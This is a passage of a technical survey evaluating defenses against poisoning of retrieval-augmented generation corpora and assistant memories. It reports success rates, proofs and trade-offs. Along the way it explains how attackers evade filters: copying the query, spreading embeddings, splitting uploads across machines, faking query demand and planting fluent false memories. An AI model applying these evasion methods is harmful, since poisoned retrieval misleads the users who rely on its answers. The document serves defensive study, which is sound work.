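| GMTP | 2.1% | 9.3% | 6.9% | 0.300 | 14.6 |
| RAGuard | 37.7% | 30.7% | 38.5% | 0.431 | 118.2 |
| ProGRank | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.304 | 4.7 |

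F1 measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one, from 0 to 1. ProGRank reduced F1 on HotpotQA by about 30% when there was no attack. GRADA, which is much faster, reduced it by about 43%, and RAGuard reduced it by almost nothing but stopped far fewer attacks. On the other datasets, ProGRank lowered the corresponding measure from 0.235 to 0.202 on MS MARCO and raised it from 0.175 to 0.225 on Natural Questions, although the spread on Natural Questions is consistent with two runs of only 20 questions.

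The zero success rates also call for some caution. The system can still answer wrongly when an attack fails, and with ProGRank it answered 38% to 45% of the attacked questions correctly (compared with 1% to 17% without a defense). Some of ProGRank's figures must also come from small samples. Several of its accuracy figures have a standard deviation of 0.516, which is possible for values between 0 and 1 only if there are 16 or fewer of them. If an attack really worked 10% of the time, a test of ten questions would show no successes in about a third of cases.

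The more important limit is the choice of attacks. All three searched for tokens, because Yin and colleagues ran Zou's attack in its white-box form, not the black-box form that copies the question unchanged. They say that ProGRank targets "optimization-driven" poison and that they don't assume all poison is unstable. When they attacked ProGRank with passages designed to evade it, judged success rose only to between 1.6% and 3.4%. This is good evidence that attackers who rely on token search will struggle even if they know the defense. But attackers who don't use token search have no reason to produce a fragile passage.

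### Comparing passages with each other

Ordinary rerankers do little to stop poisoning attacks. *GRADA* (Zheng, Gema and colleagues, 2025) tested two, BGE-reranker and HLATR, and both left the attacks' success rate largely unchanged. Rerankers judge relevance better than a retriever does, but that doesn't filter out the poison, because it is highly relevant to the question.

GRADA instead assumes that poison resembles the question more than it resembles the honest passages around it. The system retrieves ten passages and links each pair, with stronger links between more similar passages. It gives every passage the same starting score, then repeatedly passes scores along the links, as Google's original PageRank algorithm did for web pages. Passages with strong links to other well-connected passages rank highest, and the top five go to the language model.

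One version also penalises resemblance to the question. The link between passages i and j has the weight

w = max(sim(i, j) − α × [sim(i, q) + sim(j, q)], 0)

where q is the question and α sets the size of the penalty. Take α = 0.3 and honest passages that score 0.6 with each other and 0.6 with the question. The link between two of them has a weight of 0.6 − 0.3 × 1.2 = 0.24. A poison passage that begins with a copy of the question might score 0.9 with the question but only 0.4 with the honest passages. Its links would have a weight of 0.4 − 0.3 × 1.5 = −0.05, which becomes 0, so it would be cut off from the network.

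This test covers fluent text, because its PoisonedRAG passages include the black-box kind. The researchers planted one passage per question, since five would have filled all of the undefended system's results. With GPT-3.5-Turbo and no defense, the attack succeeded on 55.7% of Natural Questions. Links based on embeddings lowered the success rate to 26.1%, links based on shared words to 13.5%, and the penalty for resembling the question to 3%. On MS MARCO, the rates in the same order were 46.5%, 29.0%, 16.5% and 8.5%.

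The last step, which penalizes copying the question, made a large difference. Both versions without it lowered the success rate on HotpotQA by only about ten points. The researchers suggest that the dataset's multi-step questions are the reason, since the genuine passages for such a question may each cover a different part of it and have little in common.

An attacker can avoid the penalty by not copying the question, though the poison passages are then retrieved somewhat less often on two of the three datasets. GRADA is left with only the comparison between passages, on which a false passage can score well. A copy of a genuine passage with one fact changed would have strong links to the original and to every passage the original resembles. GRADA would rank the copy about as high as a genuine passage and might even move it up.

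### Sturdier retrievers

An operator could also choose or train a retriever that is harder to fool. In *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) tested six recent retrievers built on large language models and two older ones. For each retriever and dataset, they used the retriever's weights to generate up to 50 gibberish passages by token search, then measured how often one reached the top 20 for questions not used in the search.

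The newer models resisted the attack much better. At least one of fifty poison passages reached the top 20 for 94.8% of Natural Questions with Contriever, 21.2% with the older BGE-M3 and 5.2% with Qwen3. Five of the eight retrievers were more vulnerable on HotpotQA, where the rate reached 43.8% for Linq, the most vulnerable of the newer models. No poison passages reached the top 20 with GTE on any dataset, but its developers haven't published how they trained it, so Li and colleagues couldn't say why. Larger models also seemed more resistant. The attack's success rate on HotpotQA fell from 25.1% for the smallest Qwen3 retriever (0.6 billion parameters) to 11.0% for the largest (8 billion).

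They then planted passages made for one retriever in the corpus of another. The second retriever returned them for fewer than 1% of questions, with every pair of retrievers and on every dataset. An attacker who uses token search without access to the target retriever, or a close imitation of it, will therefore rarely get a passage retrieved.

The study used only gibberish passages, so these figures don't show resistance to poisoning in general. Resistance to one kind of change didn't extend even to other small changes. When the researchers replaced one word of a question with a synonym, ranking quality on MS MARCO fell by 22% to 27% across the models, old and new. In the tests of RAGPart, the retrievers that resisted token search best gave much less protection against readable text. Without a defense, token search in one place succeeded for 10% of questions with GTE Large and 18% with multilingual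 E5. Adding a copy of the question succeeded for 63% and 73%, and AdvRAGgen for 70% and 81%.

Attempts to build robustness into retrievers have been less successful than picking a good model. Li and colleagues noticed that retrievers whose embeddings all point in similar directions tended to be less stable. They retrained the smallest Qwen3 model to spread its embeddings out, which lowered the average cosine similarity between documents from 0.80 to 0.14 on FiQA without harming retrieval, but the model was no more stable when users reworded their questions. Letting each word's representation depend on later words as well as earlier ones, as GTE does, brought no consistent gain either.

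Developers could go further with adversarial training, in which they generate poison passages and add them to the training data labeled as irrelevant, so that the retriever learns to score them low. This could work well against gibberish, because gibberish passages share features that a model can learn to recognize. Generating the poisons could take a lot of computing time, however. Pathmanathan and colleagues report that a single poison can take up to an hour with a long token search. At that rate, 10,000 would keep one processor busy for more than a year, though faster attacks would cut this a great deal.

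Training could also teach a retriever to give lower scores to passages that copy the question, or to off-topic paragraphs that contain a relevant sentence, since these are patterns too. But a plain falsehood has the same patterns as accurate text. To score it lower, the retriever would have to learn which facts are true, and that is subject to the limits of training on falsehoods.

### When every part of the passage is on topic

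Suppose a textbook-style paragraph gives the wrong dose of a drug. Every sentence is about the drug, so each of RAGPart's fragments scores well and all ten groups behave like those of an accurate paragraph. If RAGPart's condition counted every fragment as poisoned, all ten groups would be bad (10 − 0 − 0 = 10). RAGMask would leave the dose in place, because the words around it match a question about dosage and hiding it would hardly change the paragraph's similarity to that question. If hiding it did lower the score, hiding the right dose in an accurate paragraph should lower that paragraph's score too. For the same reason, ProGRank should rate both paragraphs about equally stable.

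Without an attack, RAGPart reduced the share of Natural Questions queries for which the retriever found a relevant document from 74% to 49%, and RAGMask reduced it to 61%. The chance of retrieving a false passage written like a relevant honest one should fall by roughly as much. The defenses might then keep out some of the falsehoods, but they would also keep out a similar share of the honest passages that contradict them.

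This reasoning applies to passages judged one at a time, and a defense that compares retrieved passages might still detect the poisoned ones. Qazi, McCrae and Nasir (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking*, come closest to testing this. They studied systems that retrieve evidence sentences for a claim and classify how true the claim is. For each claim in the training data of two datasets, the language model Gemma wrote five false or misleading sentences arguing for the wrong verdict. One true claim was that Amazon asked the public for donations to fund sick leave for contractors. The sentences planted against it cited invented "internal audits" or said that Amazon's help covered only full-time corporate staff.

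Qazi's team designed these sentences to be relevant and fluent but did not tune them against a retriever. They made up 3.1% of the evidence in one dataset and 7.4% in the other, yet they filled between 7% and 35% of the retrieved results, depending on the dataset, the retriever and the number of sentences retrieved. Relevance was enough to get many of them retrieved.

The researchers then retrieved 20 sentences per claim, kept ten, and measured how much of the poison each of three defenses removed. TrustRAG groups the sentences by their embeddings and removes the smaller group. RAGDefender looks for clusters of suspiciously similar text. The researchers developed the third, GLAD, themselves.

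| Defense | Poison removed | F1 on the LIAR-RAW dataset (two retrievers) |
|---|---|---|
| No poison, no defense | – | 0.271 / 0.266 |
| Poison, no defense | – | 0.140 / 0.133 |
| RAGDefender | 27–38% | 0.151 / 0.137 |
| TrustRAG | 54–72% | 0.201 / 0.226 |
| GLAD | 70–86% | 0.236 / 0.239 |

The detection figures look better than they are, because a system that kept ten of the 20 sentences at random would remove half of the poison. RAGDefender, whose developers reported 94% accuracy on other attacks, kept more than half of it. TrustRAG did only somewhat better than chance.

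GLAD found a signal. It measures how similar each sentence's embedding is to those of the other retrieved sentences, and whether its vocabulary sets it apart from the largest group. It then discards the ten sentences with the worst combined scores. Because it always discards ten, it also removes a good deal of honest evidence. If five of 20 sentences were poison and it caught four, it would drop six of the 15 honest ones, or 40%. That made little difference in tests without an attack, where F1 changed by at most 0.012, but a claim whose truth depends on a single sentence would be more at risk.

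Qazi and colleagues planted poison only in the training evidence and tested the classifier on clean evidence. The recovery in F1 from about 0.14 to 0.24 therefore shows that filtering protects the training of a fact-checker. It doesn't show how many users of a RAG system would get a false answer from a poisoned corpus.

GLAD and RAGDefender also make opposite assumptions. RAGDefender treats the densest cluster as the likely poison, which suits it to an attacker who plants five near-identical passages. GLAD trusts the largest group, which suits it to an attacker whose sentences are outnumbered by honest ones that agree with each other. An operator doesn't know in advance which attacker to expect. Even without an attacker, GLAD can count against a correct minority view, and RAGDefender against several honest sources that happen to agree.

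One language model wrote all of the poison, without any information about the defense. Qazi and colleagues say the most pressing next step is to test against an adaptive attacker, and suggest that such an attacker could copy the vocabulary of the other retrieved passages. Wu and colleagues' passages already came close to doing this. Against poison like that, GLAD might have to rely on its embedding measure, which on its own removed 57% to 78% of Gemma's sentences, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

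## Can it be proved that no filter works when a document is added?

Fluent poison got past many of the filters and rerankers described so far, but those failures don't rule out a better defense. In *Coverage Is Not Containment*, a preprint from August 2026, Pathak and Sharma argue that no filter that checks documents as they enter the corpus can stop an attacker who plants several passages around one question, unless it also rejects many honest uploads. They support this with a short proof and a series of experiments. The proof is sound, but it limits filters only to the extent that poison and honest uploads look alike, so the experiments have to show that they do.

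### The filter they attack

The same two researchers had proposed the filter earlier in the year as a defense against hubs, which are documents that a retriever returns for many unrelated queries. Some legitimate documents become hubs by accident, but attackers can also build them on purpose, as Zhong and colleagues did with their gibberish passages. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on image search in which one planted item ranked first for more than 21,000 of 25,000 test queries. The paper's tool scans an existing index for hubs, so a newly added hub can affect users until the next scan. *When Global Gating Is Enough* (Pathak and Sharma, 2026) aims to close this gap by checking each document before it enters the index.

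Their filter, the admission gate, relies on a fixed set of test queries. For each test query qᵢ, it stores τᵢ, the score of the document that currently ranks k-th. A new document d would enter the top-k for that query if it scored higher than τᵢ. The gate computes the share of test queries for which this happens,

h(d) = (number of test queries with sim(d, qᵢ) > τᵢ) ÷ (number of test queries)

and rejects the document if h(d) reaches a threshold. With 5,571 test queries and k = 10, the threshold that rejected 1% of a sample of honest documents was 0.0007. Since 0.0007 × 5,571 ≈ 3.9, the gate rejects a document that would reach the top ten for about four test queries.

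The gate caught all the hubs that the researchers aimed at queries in general, and an average of 91% of the hubs that they turned into gibberish text. It rejected only 1.1% of honest definitions and overviews. But it also rejected 86% of the 1,000 honest documents that had become the biggest hubs by accident, so an operator would have to review these by hand or admit them because of their source. The researchers did not cover attacks on a single query or attacks that use several documents, and their second paper combines the two.

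### Ten quiet documents around one question

The gate judges each document alone, and a document can rank first for one question without ranking high for four test queries. Pathak and Sharma began with the most aggressive case, a document with the same embedding as the target query. The gate admitted it for 50.6% of 10,200 queries, more often when few test queries lay near the target. For the remaining queries, moving the embedding slightly away from the average query usually got the document admitted, and the moved embedding typically still had a cosine of 0.986 with the target.

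One document fills only one of the ten slots, so the attacker planted ten documents with slight variations on the same embedding. Each had a cosine of about 0.98 with the target query, far above the 0.68 needed to reach the top ten. The ten documents took 9.96 of the ten slots on average, and the gate admitted all of them 99% of the time. They also took 9.9 slots in a live approximate index, the kind production systems use. An attacker with five documents took five slots. The attack should take about the same effort in a much larger corpus, because few legitimate documents have a cosine as high as 0.98 with a query.

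Pathak and Sharma tested a filter that flags documents for being unusually similar to others in the same batch. With its threshold set to flag 1% of genuine uploads on a single topic, it caught every group of poison documents whose embeddings were close together. But the attacker can spread the embeddings out. Suppose each embedding is q + δg, rescaled to length 1, where q is the query's embedding and g is a random direction of length 1 perpendicular to q. Its cosine with the query is 1/√(1 + δ²), and two such documents have a cosine of about 1/(1 + δ²) with each other. Raising δ from 0.1 to 0.7 lowers the cosine with the query from 0.995 to 0.82 and the cosine between documents from 0.99 to 0.67, so the documents resemble each other much less but still score high enough to reach the top ten.

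The researchers then added a filter that counts how many test queries the documents in a batch have in common. With the gate and both batch filters in place, the attacker still took 4.5 of the ten slots. Tightening the filters made no difference at any false-positive rate up to 10%. The attack disappeared only when the filters flagged any two documents that shared a test query, which also flagged every genuine upload on a single topic.

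The result held on a second corpus of general web text, where the attacker kept 7.8 slots, and with five retrievers. The researchers set up the filters from scratch for each retriever.

| Retriever | Single planted documents admitted | Slots taken despite all three filters (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| MiniLM-L6 | 61% | 8.3 |
| BGE-base | 74% | 8.7 |
| BGE-large | 69% | 8.8 |
| GTE-large | 78% | 7.6 |
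| E5-large | 9% | 9.3 |

The E5-large row shows that a strict gate is not enough. The gate rejected 91% of the single documents, but the attacker got more slots than on any other retriever.

BGE-large is also the retriever from the main test, where the attacker kept only 4.5 slots. Pathak and Sharma attribute the difference to the new setup and claim only that some of the attack always survives. Still, the number of slots nearly doubled with the same retriever, so it depends heavily on how the operator configures the filters. Cutting the number of test queries from 5,570 to 1,114 also raised the attacker's share from 4.4 to 8.8 slots. The experiment used no more than 5,570 queries, so it is unclear how far a larger set would reduce the attack.

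### The bound

These results cover only the filters the researchers built, but the proof covers every rule that flags a batch of new documents based on their embeddings and the test queries.

Let A be the probability distribution of attack batches and B that of honest batches of the same size. Their total-variation distance, TV(A, B), is the largest difference between the probabilities that A and B give to the same set of batches. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if no batch could come from both. The bound then follows in three steps:

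1. A filter flags some set F of possible batches.
2. Its detection rate is A(F), the probability that an attack batch falls in F, and its false-positive rate is B(F).
3. A(F) − B(F) can't be larger than the largest such difference over all sets, so

detection rate − false-positive rate ≤ TV(A, B)

The bound also holds for a filter that decides partly at random, since such a filter is an average of filters that don't.

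Suppose the distance is 0.05 and the operator accepts a false-positive rate of 1%. The filter can then catch at most 6% of attacks. An operator who wanted to catch 90% would have to flag at least 85% of honest batches.

Even the best filter may catch fewer attacks than the bound allows. Suppose every batch is tight, medium or loose. Attack batches are 10% tight, 60% medium and 30% loose, and honest ones are 5% tight, 60% medium and 35% loose. The distance is 0.05, and a filter that flags all tight batches reaches the bound, with a detection rate of 10% and a false-positive rate of 5%. To lower the false-positive rate to 1%, the filter could flag one tight batch in five, but it would then catch 2% of attacks instead of the 6% that the bound allows.

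The same inequality appears in research on detecting AI-written text. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) uses it to argue that detection gets harder as language models write more like people. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, calculates that if human and AI text are equally common, even an ideal detector is wrong (1 − TV)/2 of the time. For a TV of 0.05, that is 47.5%, close to the 50% error rate of guessing.

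*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) replies that a detector has more evidence when it sees more samples from the same source. If single documents had a distance of 0.05 and the documents in a batch were independent, ten of them together could have a distance of up to 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40. Comparing whole batches, as Pathak and Sharma do, gives the defender this extra evidence, but it also gives the attacker a reason to keep the documents apart. Large indexes often run on several machines. If each machine checks only its own uploads, an attacker can send one document to each, and no batch filter will see two of them together.

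The inequality holds for any two distributions, so it doesn't by itself show that poisoned passages are hard to detect. If the distance between the distributions were 0.95, the inequality would allow a filter to catch up to 96% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%. The claim that ingestion-time filters can't work therefore depends on the distance being small.

### How far apart are attacks and honest uploads?

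Pathak and Sharma try to show that no filter works when a document is added. They train a classifier on thousands of attack and honest batches. Its inputs describe how similar the documents in a batch are, how their embeddings spread out, how close they lie to the test queries and how many of those queries they would rank for.

The classifier separated attacks from batches of ordinary documents perfectly (AUC 1.00, where 0.5 is chance), but it did so by recognising where the batches lay. To get past the gate, an attack has to be in an area that the test queries cover poorly, and ordinary documents are mostly elsewhere. The researchers argue that an honest user's documents on a new niche topic could land in the same kind of area, so they constructed honest uploads by taking tight groups of real documents and placing their embeddings where the gate would admit them. The classifier's AUC for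 separating attacks from these uploads was 0.46. With its threshold set to flag 1% of a stream of honest batches that included the constructed uploads, it caught 4.2% of attacks and flagged 3.8% of the constructed uploads.

The fairer comparison depends on how often honest uploads land where the attacks do. The published figures give a rough estimate of the rate the researchers assumed. The classifier separated all other honest batches perfectly, so nearly all its false alarms probably came from the constructed uploads. If 3.8% of those uploads amounted to 1% of the whole stream, they made up about 26% of the stream (0.01 ÷ 0.038).

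The result depends largely on this share. Suppose a share s of honest batches looks exactly like attacks and the rest look completely different. A filter with a false-positive rate of f can catch at most f ÷ s of the attacks. With s = 26% and f = 1%, that is 3.8%, close to the measured 4.2%. With s = 5% it would be 20%, and with s = 1% the filter could catch every attack. The total-variation distance in this example is 1 − s, so in a stream with 26% constructed uploads it would be about 0.74, still far from zero. Pathak and Sharma did not measure how often real uploads fall into these areas.

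However, there is good reason to include niche uploads. A filter that rejects everything in poorly covered areas could, like the embedding detector of Xian and colleagues, block honest documents just because their subject is new, even if its overall false-positive rate is low.

But the constructed uploads may also be unrealistically close to queries. The attack's documents had a cosine of 0.98 with a query. Real documents seldom come that close, since 0.68 was enough to reach the top ten. If the constructed uploads were as close as the attack's documents, they resembled a page that repeats a user's question almost word for word more than a typical manual.

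Even the AUC of 0.46 doesn't show that the distance is near zero. The distance is the largest gap between detection rate and false-positive rate that any rule can achieve, so one classifier's gap is only a lower limit on it. *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance* (2024) makes the same point and adds that a classifier gives a good estimate only if its error is close to the lowest possible. Pathak and Sharma mistakenly treat their best classifier's performance as an upper limit on how well any ingestion-time rule could do.

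The classifier also saw summaries of each batch, not the 10 × 1,024 numbers in its embeddings, so it could have missed a small but consistent difference in a single entry. Its failure still makes a simple signal in the shape or position of a batch unlikely. The failure also fits a geometric argument. Rotating a group of embeddings leaves every cosine between them unchanged, so an attacker who could place embeddings freely could copy the shape of a genuine upload exactly.

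Attackers have to write text, though, and several studies have found that passages written for one target question form a recognisable group. *CleanBase* (2026) reports that poison passages for the same question form tight clusters, while the 2.68 million honest passages in Natural Questions are more scattered. In *GuardRAG* (2026), retrieved poison passages were closer to each other than to honest passages in 896 of 900 cases. That test used existing attacks, which were not designed to avoid a check for this similarity.

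Honest passages about the same fact also form groups, which makes the test less reliable. *Consistency Is the Attack Surface* (Li, Guo and Xu, 2026) scores how tightly retrieved passages cluster around the user's question. The score separated poisoned from clean questions with an AUC between 0.657 and 0.740, depending on the embedding model. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* proves that no detector's AUC can exceed ½ + TV − TV²/2, where TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions it is separating. By that bound, the distance between the poisoned and clean cases was at least about 0.17 to 0.28. That is well above zero, but the score depends on the user's question, which a filter doesn't have when a document is added.

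Rewording makes groups of planted passages harder to find. *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG* (2026) compared groups of identical planted passages with groups that made the same claim in different words. A filter based on shared words caught all the identical groups and none of the reworded ones. A filter based on embeddings also caught all the identical groups, but it had to flag many more pairs of honest passages on the same topic to catch more of the reworded ones. Pathak and Sharma describe the same trade-off, but it was less extreme in this test on written text than their results suggest.

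### From ten slots to a false answer

Most of the attacks above consist of computed embeddings. To test the effect on answers, Pathak and Sharma wrote ten actual passages per target query. Each contained the words of the query followed by a claim such as "the correct answer is ZQX-77341", a meaningless code. The gate admitted all ten, and they took all ten slots. The language model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, then gave the code as its answer for 88% of targets, compared with 0% without the planted passages.

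The passages were also fluent. Their median perplexity under GPT-2 was 33, compared with 41 for the corpus, and a perplexity filter set to a 1% false-positive rate flagged none of them. When the researchers instead used token search to turn the computed embeddings into text, the median perplexity was about 32,000 and the filter flagged every passage.

The 88% is hard to apply to realistic attacks. No honest passage contradicted the code, and the model saw no honest passages because the planted ones filled all ten slots. The 0% baseline shows only that the model doesn't produce this code by chance. Someone who wants to mislead users would plant a believable answer, such as a wrong drug dose. The model might resist it if it conflicts with what the model learned in training, or might accept it more readily than a meaningless code.

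The fluent passages might also have failed the batch filters. Ten short passages that repeat the same question and claim are nearly identical, and the batch similarity filter caught every tight group of embeddings. Pathak and Sharma report only that the fluent passages passed the gate, which checks one document at a time. The attack that passed the batch filters consisted of computed embeddings, and it kept 4.5 slots instead of ten. Pathak and Sharma therefore don't show that a set of fluent passages can pass all their filters and still change the answer. An attacker could probably create such a set by rewording the passages, but it might fill fewer slots and succeed less often.

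A simple check run when a user asks a question would probably catch the fluent passages too. In *CamoDocs*, Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026) removed any retrieved passage with a stretch of text that closely matched the user's question. Attacks that copy the question, including those of Zou and colleagues and CorruptRAG, then succeeded less than 12% of the time on every dataset and model tested. The check had little effect on accuracy when there was no attack, because legitimate documents rarely match a full question so closely. It can't run when a document is added, because nobody has asked the question yet.

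### Which rules does the proof cover?

The abstract of *Coverage Is Not Containment* says that no admission-time defense stops the attack, but the proof covers only rules that use the embeddings of new documents and the test queries. It does not cover rules that use the text itself, much of which is lost in an embedding. Nor does it cover rules that compare a new document with stored documents on the same subject, check its claims against a trusted record, or check who sent it. Pathak and Sharma acknowledge that perplexity filters fall outside the proof, so they tested one separately. They also recommend checking sources and propose a detector that runs after documents are added, using the questions users actually ask.

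In both the bound and the informal argument about relevant falsehoods, a filter fails because honest documents produce the same evidence as poison, so a cleverer algorithm can't help. If the distance is known, the bound also gives the number of honest batches a filter must reject to catch a given share of attacks.

But the bound is narrower in other respects. It concerns batches of embeddings before any query arrives, whereas the informal argument concerns a single passage and a rule that can read both the passage and the query. The bound also doesn't depend on whether the documents are true, so it would apply equally to ten accurate passages placed around one question and to ten false ones, which could produce the same embeddings.

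The inequality also works for rules that read text, if A and B are distributions of texts. The distance then depends on the false claim. It is close to 1 for the claim that Berlin is the capital of France, which honest documents almost never make. For the hotel booking memo, however, an attacker could copy the company's template and pick a limit that the company might plausibly have set. If planted memos have the same distribution as genuine ones, the distance is 0, and a filter with a false-positive rate of 1% catches 1% of the planted memos. Another text filter with the same false-positive rate would catch no more, but finding out who sent the memo might help.

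## Which signals outside the passage can still help retrieval?

No text filter can separate a well-forged memo about the hotel booking limit from a genuine one. But a retrieval system can record facts that aren't in the memo's text, such as which account uploaded it, when it arrived and which questions have retrieved it. Suppose the finance department's account uploads 99% of the genuine expense memos, and the attacker can't use that account. Rejecting expense memos from every other account would then catch all the planted memos and lose 1% of the genuine ones. Including the uploading account in the comparison raises the total-variation distance between planted and genuine memos from 0 to at least 0.99. If the attacker steals the finance account's password, the distance falls back to 0.

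The argument about relevant falsehoods shows that a passage's text may contain no evidence against it, but the system may still have other evidence when it retrieves the passage. The bound on filters for new documents also leaves this possibility open, because it doesn't cover senders, dates or query logs.

### Who retrieves the new documents?

Pathak and Sharma used query logs to detect groups of planted passages that had got past their filters for new documents. Their detector runs while people use the system and flags groups that are new and that hardly any ordinary query retrieves. It combines recency, which is the share of a query's top-k that entered the corpus within a recent window, with demand concentration, which measures how few different queries retrieve the same group of new documents. Questions from various people should retrieve ten honest pages on a new subject, but ten passages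 planted around one target question should turn up for almost nothing else.

The researchers planted a group of passages for each of 300 target queries and added 300 honest uploads, each on a single topic. The detector caught every attack at a false-positive rate of 1%, whereas their best classifier for new documents had caught 4.2%. With no misses in 300 attacks, the true miss rate is unlikely to be much above 1%, so this is strong evidence that the detector works against the attack they tested.

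However, the test may have exaggerated the difference in demand. The detector correctly ignored 714 ordinary queries that retrieved honest new documents, or about 2.4 per upload if each query retrieved one upload. Honest and planted groups may therefore have differed by a query or two, and a manual that one employee consults once a year could look like an attack. The queries also came from research datasets, which probably contain few rewordings of the same question. In a company where hundreds of employees ask about the hotel limit in their own words, all of their queries would retrieve the planted group.

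Pathak and Sharma name four ways an attacker could evade the detector. The attacker could target a popular question and settle for some of the ten slots, since ordinary users would then supply the demand. The attacker could also spread the passages over several popular questions, so that no group depends on a single query, or add them so slowly that the early ones no longer count as recent. Finally, the attacker could create demand by sending the system invented queries. The first method is the most worrying, because popular questions are often the ones most worth attacking.

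A new group of documents has a demand of one query when someone first retrieves it, whether the group is honest or planted. The operator has to either let some users see the documents before the log can be used to tell the two apart, or hold back every new document until enough people have asked about it.

A single planted passage gives the detector almost no evidence. It fills one of the ten slots, so the recency measure is 10%, the same as for any query that retrieves one new legitimate page. There is also no group of passages to examine. The filter for new documents often admits such a passage too, and CorruptRAG showed that one can be enough for an attack to succeed.

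An operator could instead track demand for each document separately. Thornton tested a score that compares how often sensitive queries and harmless ones retrieve a document:

score = sensitive retrievals ÷ (sensitive retrievals + harmless retrievals)

A document retrieved by nine sensitive queries and one harmless query scores 0.9. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, this score caught 16.7% of the poison in a technical corpus and 66.7% in a corpus of Wikipedia articles. Thornton expects fewer than ten false alarms a day, which is 0.01% of the documents and so assumes each document is checked once a day. The detection rates are rough because the cross-corpus part of the study had only nine attacks per corpus. The attacks also used pairs of passages that a token search had tuned to appear for particular queries and stay hidden otherwise.

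A plain falsehood about a drug dose would probably be harder to catch this way. The same questions retrieve both it and the accurate page, so the two would have similar scores. An honest page on a specialised, sensitive subject would also score close to 1.

### Holding new documents back

Recency can also serve as a reason to wait. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Provisional Visibility*, designed a probation period for systems that add documents continuously. A new document becomes searchable at once, but only until a deadline. If a verifier hasn't approved it by then, the system hides it until approval arrives. The time for which an unverified document can appear in results is therefore limited:

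exposure ≤ deadline + time the search takes to stop returning the document

A separate scheduler enforces the deadline, so a long queue at the verifier can't extend it.

The researchers tested this on 600 newsgroup posts with an overloaded verifier and a one-second deadline. Their planted passages repeated a target query and added assertive filler. In the median run, the test queries retrieved poison 49 times with no checks, 34 times when the verifier worked in the background without a deadline, and seven times with the deadline. Hiding every document until approval reduced the number to zero, but honest documents then took 6.3 seconds to become searchable, compared with three milliseconds under the deadline. However, with the deadline, all six honest documents in each run expired before the verifier reached them, and most became searchable again about five seconds later.

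The verifier in these runs always correctly identified which documents were poison. A real detector used in its place caught 125 of 128 poison passages built by the recipe it was calibrated on, but only 4 of 64 built another way. It also rejected 65 of 320 honest documents. Once the detector wrongly approved a passage, the deadline no longer applied, and the passage stayed visible until the end of the test.

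Probation limits how long a poison passage can do harm while someone checks it, but the check still has to catch it. For a plain falsehood, that may mean asking a person or consulting a trusted record, which could take days instead of seconds. An operator who hides new documents until they are checked loses much of the benefit of fresh information. Letting unchecked documents expire after a short deadline has nearly the same result a little later, because most will expire before anyone has checked them.

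### Weighting a passage by its source

In *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026) multiplied each passage's similarity score by a trust weight for its type of source. The weight was 0.95 for peer-reviewed work, 0.90 for government pages, 0.50 for blogs and 0.30 for AI-generated pages. A false paragraph on an AI-generated page with a similarity of 0.85 would then score 0.26, while a peer-reviewed paper with a similarity of 0.60 would score 0.57.

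The researchers tested the weighting with ten queries on 120 health documents, ten of them written to mislead. The share of relevant documents in the top five rose from 48% to 72%. The share of misleading ones fell only from 32% to 28%, and it rose for two queries. The misleading documents were labelled as AI-generated or user-generated, which favours the defense. When the researchers gave such documents better labels, the weighting was less effective at suppressing them. Ten queries are too few to show much more than that the method doesn't reliably keep out poison, even when the labels are right.

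A larger test comes from a related problem, the stored memories of AI assistants. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, took 120 questions about long chat histories and planted three false memories for each. For example, if the user had 20 Spotify playlists, the planted memory was a short exchange in which the assistant said there were 15. A language model wrote the memories in one pass, reusing the question's wording but not tuning them against the retriever. The false memories made up 1.2% of the stored text and cut the assistant's accuracy from 85% to 30%. A four-stage content filter that worked well against planted instructions rejected none of the 360 false memories.

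The memory system ranks its entries by a weighted sum. Leaving out the minor terms, this is

score = a × similarity + b × trust

where trust is 0.7 for the user's own conversations and 0 for material from untrusted channels such as web pages. An untrusted memory therefore outranks one of the user's own only if its similarity is higher by more than 0.7 × b ÷ a. With the default settings, a = 0.60 and b = 0.15, this margin is 0.175. The planted memories were about 0.32 closer to the question than the genuine evidence, so the default made no measurable difference (accuracy was 31.7%). Changing the settings to a = 0.45 and b = 0.35 raised the margin to 0.544.

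Karunanidhi tested the heavier weight on three versions of the stored history. They differed in what carried the untrusted label.

| Untrusted material | Accuracy without weighting | Accuracy with the heavier weight |
|---|---|---|
| Only the planted memories | 30.0% | 47.5% |
| Planted memories and many honest ones that were irrelevant to the question | 31.7% | 70.0% |
| The genuine evidence, with nothing planted | 85.8% | 4.2% |

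The second result overstates the benefit, because the weight also removed a lot of irrelevant text that had made the questions harder. In the third, the weight kept all the genuine evidence out of the 15 retrieved memories for every question, and the assistant mostly replied that it didn't know. Karunanidhi concludes that no setting of such a weight is usable, but the experiments covered only two settings. A system in which untrusted material rarely holds the answer could also reasonably accept losing that evidence.

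Source weighting can favor a government page over a blog, but no setting lets it choose between passages from equally trusted sources, such as two blogs. The trust term is the same for both, so their order depends only on similarity. A weight that lets in an honest web page will also let in any planted web page that is closer to the question. With the heavier weight, the planted memories in the first version still filled about 1.3 of the 15 slots on average, while the honest evidence in the third version filled none.

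### Where do trust scores come from?

Pathak and Sharma point out that open corpora often have no reliable identity to attach a score to. Search rank can be a substitute, and *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) uses it or another reliability signal when selecting evidence. Account age and editorial review could also be factors in the multiplication above, such as 0.5 for an account less than a month old or 1 for a page that an editor has approved. None of these studies measured how well such factors work, and an attacker can wait for an account to age.

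A system can also estimate reliability from a source's record. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, split the corpus by source and search each part separately. For a set of test questions, a language model writes one answer from each source, or "I don't know" if the source has nothing relevant. The system starts with equal weights, takes a weighted vote on each question and measures how often each source agrees with the result. It then sets the source's weight to

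weight = N × (share of answers that agreed) − 1

where N is the number of sources, and repeats the vote with the new weights until they settle. With nine sources, one that agrees 90% of the time gets a weight of 7.1, and one that agrees 10% of the time gets −0.1.

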